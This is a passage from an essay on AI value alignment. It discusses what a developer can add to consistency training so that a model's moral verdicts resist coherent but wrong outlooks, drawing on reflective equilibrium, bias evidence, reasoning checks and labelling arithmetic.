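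Real models seem much harder to mislead. Alizadeh and colleagues ran searches on everyday moral claims, and these didn't end in an inverted morality. Since even randomly labelled examples can help a model, a few wrong labels probably don't easily change the task it infers.

One reason is that the word "wrong" has a settled use in the training text, where writers connect it with blame, guilt, apology and punishment. A labelling on which theft is fine and kindness is wrong fits badly with these connections, so a developer could make inversion harder by adding claims such as "the thief should apologize". An inverted outlook could reverse those claims too, but it would then be even further from anything people have written. Few authors have worked out a complete inverted morality, so the model should also be worse at predicting its verdicts. If the model gave each verdict a probability of only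 85%, their score would fall from −51 to about −163.

None of this helps much against fanatical outlooks. Real persecutors have mostly held ordinary views about theft, promises and kindness to neighbours, but denied that these protect some group of people. Suppose 20 of 1,000 cases involve wrongs against such a group. An outlook that excuses all 20 agrees with ordinary morality on the other 980, and the model needs only one extra rule to predict the exceptions. Many people have also defended such outlooks at length, so the model may have learned them well.

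Current models appear to resist this somewhat. In the experiment on human rights, the search made the models more likely to extend each right to every group. But universal rights are prominent in modern text. A model trained mostly on the writing of a slaveholding society could predict the exclusion of slaves just as easily.

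## What has to be added to consistency

A developer needs an anchor to reject a coherent outlook that excludes slaves from moral concern. An anchor is a judgment or piece of evidence that deserves weight for some reason other than its fit with other judgments and evidence.

### Fictions that fit together

The philosopher Richard Brandt argued in 1979 that reflective equilibrium has no such anchor. In a passage quoted in Weissbord's *Rawlsian Relativism and Background Theories*, he wrote that firm conviction gives a moral belief "a status no better than fiction", and asked why one coherent set of fictions should be better than another. People's moral beliefs depend largely on the tradition they grew up in, so Brandt thought that making them coherent might only reshuffle their prejudices. Peter Singer had already asked in 1974 why we shouldn't assume that these beliefs come from discarded religions,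 warped views of sex, and customs that some group once needed to survive.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Brandt objected that nobody had given a reason to think that the strength of a moral belief matches its credibility. The same objection applies to any method that settles conflicts between a model's verdicts by keeping the most confident ones.

In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1971) starts from questions he thinks we have judged carefully and impartially, such as whether racial discrimination is unjust. We are much less sure how to distribute wealth and authority, so he tests principles against our firm convictions and uses them to guide our judgment where we are unsure. Requiring care and impartiality excludes a slaveholder's confidence that slavery is acceptable, because the slaveholder profits from it, but it doesn't exclude the same confidence in a neighbour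 who has nothing to gain.

Intuitionists think that some moral judgments deserve trust without support from other beliefs. On one version, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, these are our intuitive moral judgments, though we may still have to give some up. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick relied instead on a few general axioms, such as that one person's good matters no more than another's. According to Schmidt's *Sidgwick, Reflective Equilibrium and the Triviality Charge*, Singer reads Sidgwick as testing an apparent axiom by asking whether it was precise, whether it still seemed self-evident on reflection, whether it conflicted with other axioms, and whether people agreed on it. A developer would get different anchors from these two kinds of intuitionist, and the anchors might lead to opposite verdicts on whether a surgeon may kill one person to save five patients.

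Beisbart and Brun (2024), in *Is there a defensible conception of reflective equilibrium?*, concede a good deal to Brandt by holding that coherence can boost credibility but can't create it. Some of the judgments that survive reflection must therefore have credibility of their own, though this is never enough by itself to justify a judgment. C. I. Lewis made a similar point about witnesses. Baumberger and Brun require that "enough" judgments have this credibility, but how many is enough remains an open question.

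Beisbart and Brun also answer the objection that confidence isn't credibility. They say that the two go together reasonably well in a normal person, and that anyone who isn't a sceptic about justification has to assume so. This is harder to assume about a language model, which may be confident only because thousands of pages repeat one opinion.

Norman Daniels thinks it is too early to demand that moral judgments be shown to be credible. According to *Does Reflective Equilibrium Solve the Problem?* (2007), he expects that we can tell which judgments are reliable only once we are closer to equilibrium and better understand what moral facts might be. A developer who has a model to release can't wait that long.

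### A few firm verdicts

The simplest anchor is a short list of verdicts that the developer is sure of, such as that slavery is wrong. Training uses these verdicts as fixed labels, and the model's other judgments have to cohere with them. The hybrid methods described earlier, which combined labelled easy questions with unlabelled hard ones, were an attempt at this, with mixed results.

Rawls treats firm convictions as only provisionally fixed, and a developer can copy this by giving each anchor a high probability instead of locking it. In the log-odds used earlier, an anchor at 99% counts for 4.6 and an ordinary verdict at 60% counts for 0.41, so it takes twelve ordinary verdicts to overturn one anchor. This threshold is sensible if the twelve verdicts are independent, but verdicts from one model often aren't.

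This kind of anchor depends on the developer's firm verdicts being right and relevant to the contested cases. Many of those verdicts aren't relevant. For example, knowing that slavery is wrong does little to settle whether someone may lie to a mother with dementia.

### Evidence of bias and self-interest

A developer can also ask where a verdict came from. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt told people about a brother and sister who sleep together once, use two kinds of contraception, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. Most people said the siblings had done something wrong and gave reasons, such as the danger of inbreeding. When they realized the story ruled these reasons out, many kept their verdict.

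Singer (2005), in *Ethics and Intuitions*, combines this research with Joshua Greene's brain-imaging experiments on trolley cases. Our ancestors knew violence only at close quarters, so the thought of pushing a man off a footbridge provokes an emotional reaction that the thought of throwing a switch does not. People who approved of pushing him took longer to answer, and Singer suggests that they had used reasoning to overcome this reaction. Others defend emotional intuitions as benign "short-cuts", as *The Epistemology of Ethical Intuitions* points out.

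An evolutionary explanation doesn't by itself discredit a judgment. Singer gives the same kind of explanation for why people love their own children more than strangers and resent those who take favours without returning them. A developer who discounted every judgment that evolution explains would also discount much of parental duty and fairness. To discredit the verdict on the footbridge, Singer also needs the moral claim that killing at close quarters is no worse than killing from a distance. He accepts that Greene's data alone can't prove any moral view right or wrong.

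Self-interest is an easier case. Rawls points out that a man who knows he is rich may find it rational to argue that taxes for welfare are unjust, while a poor man would argue the opposite. He therefore imagines people choosing principles without knowing their own position. The consistency training described earlier could do something similar for a model if its target is the verdict the model gives when it doesn't know which party is asking.

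If a bias has already shaped a verdict, the developer can give that verdict less weight. Suppose a model is 95% confident that a tenant is to blame, and the developer finds that this confidence rests entirely on landlords' accounts. Resetting the probability to 50% brings the log-odds to zero, so the search can now reverse the verdict without a penalty. It can also keep the verdict, since the landlords may have been right.

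All this assumes that the developer can tell a distortion from an insight. Beisbart and Brun report the objection that filters on judgments, such as Rawls's requirement that the person judging be calm, presuppose answers to moral questions. Someone who is angry about how a colleague was treated may have noticed an injustice that calmer people missed.

### Facts and background theories

Some moral verdicts rest on factual mistakes. A model's approval of boiling lobsters alive, for example, might rest on the mistaken claim that they feel nothing. The developer can add factual claims to the set, label them using scientific sources, and let the moral verdicts adjust to fit them. Beisbart and Brun describe a similar case in gambling, where probability theory gives people a reason to stop believing that a run of losses makes a win more likely.

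Facts can support a moral conclusion only together with a moral premise, such as that a lobster's pain matters. They can expose a view that depends on false beliefs, but Gibbard's Caligula has no false beliefs.

Factual beliefs, like any background theory, also need support that doesn't come from the moral verdict they are used to defend. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who defends the view that nobody should be very badly off with two theories: that nobody should be badly off except through their own choice, and that nobody is responsible for their choices. If they believe the claim about responsibility only because they think nobody should be very badly off, their defense is circular. A developer could test a model for this by asking whether lobsters feel pain in two separate conversations, one of which has already raised the ethics of boiling them.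 If the answers differ, the model may be changing its factual claims to suit its moral verdict.

### The reasons behind a verdict

Two models can give the same verdict, one for a good reason and one for a bad one. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveyed 69 papers that evaluate the moral competence of language models. All but one assessed verdicts, and 52 compared them with a reference standard such as crowdworkers' answers. Only 27 assessed the quality of the reasoning, and none checked whether the reasons a model gave had led to its verdict.

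Snoswell and colleagues don't think there is a usable answer key for moral questions, except in extreme cases. They would expect from a model what we expect from one another in a society where people disagree: verdicts within an acceptable range, adequate reasons for them, consistency across morally similar cases, and reasonable mistakes.

They also propose a way to train for this. Researchers would collect many examples of good moral reasoning under a range of theories, train a second model to recognize it, and use that model's scores as the reward. This relies on arguments being easier to judge than to produce. To make the judging more reliable, they suggest breaking an argument into steps and comparing each step with what experts do.

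A developer could also test whether a model's verdict depends on the reason it gives. If the model excuses the landlord because the tenant was careless, the developer can rewrite the case with a careful tenant. If the model still excuses the landlord, the new verdict needs a different reason.

This anchor should remove views that nobody can defend well, perhaps including indifference to pain on Tuesdays. It does much less to separate views that have able defenders. In MOREBENCH, expert arguments for opposite conclusions scored almost the same. Snoswell and colleagues can accept that, since they want users and communities to be able to steer a model within the acceptable range. But a fanatic can also argue validly from facts and principles to a conclusion, and then he is excluded only by the limits of that range, which somebody has to set.

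### How many labels it takes to choose a view

Suppose these anchors leave eight coherent views, one of them is correct, and the developer knows what each one implies. The developer finds a case where an act is wrong on four of the views and permissible on the other four. A trustworthy verdict on that case leaves four views, a second case leaves two, and a third leaves one. In general, choosing among $K$ views takes at least $\log_2 K$ yes/no verdicts, so 20 could be enough for about a million views.

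This is the best case. If only one view dissents on each question, finding the correct one among eight can take seven verdicts. (The accuracy bound discussed earlier required far more labels, partly because they were for randomly chosen questions instead of the most informative ones.)

Now suppose the labeller is wrong 10% of the time. All three verdicts are then right with probability $0.9^3$, or 73%, and any mistake selects the wrong view. The developer can improve the odds by asking several labellers and taking the majority:

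| Labellers per question | 8 views: total labels | 8 views: chance of choosing correctly | About a million views: total labels | About a million views: chance of choosing correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 73% | 20 | 12% |
| 3 | 9 | 92% | 60 | 57% |
| 5 | 15 | 97% | 100 | 84% |
| 7 | 21 | 99% | 140 | 95% |

These figures hold only if the labellers make their mistakes independently. If a whole society is wrong about one of the three questions, adding more labellers from that society won't correct the error.

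An error rate of 10% may also be optimistic. The remaining views will mostly agree on easy cases, so only contested cases can separate them, and labellers are least reliable on those. If each labeller is wrong 40% of the time, a majority vote needs about 130 labellers per question to be right 99% of the time, compared with five at an error rate of 10%.

The method fails if the correct view isn't among the eight. Any three answers match exactly one view on the list, so the developer always finds a match and gets no sign that the correct view is missing. For example, insect suffering might matter a great deal even though none of the eight views gives it any weight. If the three questions are about promises, lies and theft, the developer will pick the view that is right about those and then apply it to pesticides, where it will wrongly ignore the harm to insects.

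Extra labels can reveal the problem. If the chosen view is wrong in 10% of cases, 29 correct labels on random cases have a 95% chance of exposing at least one mistake. If 10% of the labels are themselves wrong, the correct view will conflict with 10% of them and the chosen view with 18%. Telling those two rates apart reliably takes about 200 labels. The developer would then know that the chosen view is mistaken, but would still have to find a better one. If the labellers also ignore insects, their labels won't reveal the mistake.

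### Who chooses the anchors

Choosing an anchor is itself a moral judgment, and Singer's argument shows how hard it is to avoid relying on one. After casting doubt on many intuitions, he still needs the claim that one death is a lesser tragedy than five. He calls this a "rational intuition" and says it doesn't seem to be a product of evolution. But someone could find it just as evident that a surgeon may not kill a patient for his organs, and could ask why that intuition doesn't count as rational too. Sandberg (2011) defends reflective equilibrium against Singer partly by examining Singer's own method.

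A developer could justify one anchor by appealing to another, but the second would need justifying too. Beisbart and Brun accept this. They hold that the theories we use to decide which judgments to trust must themselves be justified through reflective equilibrium, so justification ultimately depends on the whole system of beliefs. A coherent fanatic could defend his own system, with its different anchors, in the same way.

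Anchors can still greatly reduce the number of moral judgments that a developer has to make. Suppose there are 1,000 contested cases and eight views, and any two views disagree on 200 of the cases. Labelling every case by hand with a 10% error rate produces about 100 wrong verdicts. Using 15 labels to choose a view, as in the table, picks the correct one about 97% of the time and otherwise gets 200 cases wrong, so it produces about five wrong verdicts on average. This advantage disappears if the correct view is missing from the list and the closest one gets about 100 cases wrong. But a developer can publish the 15 labels and the list of views, and people who disagree can point to the label they reject or the view that is missing.
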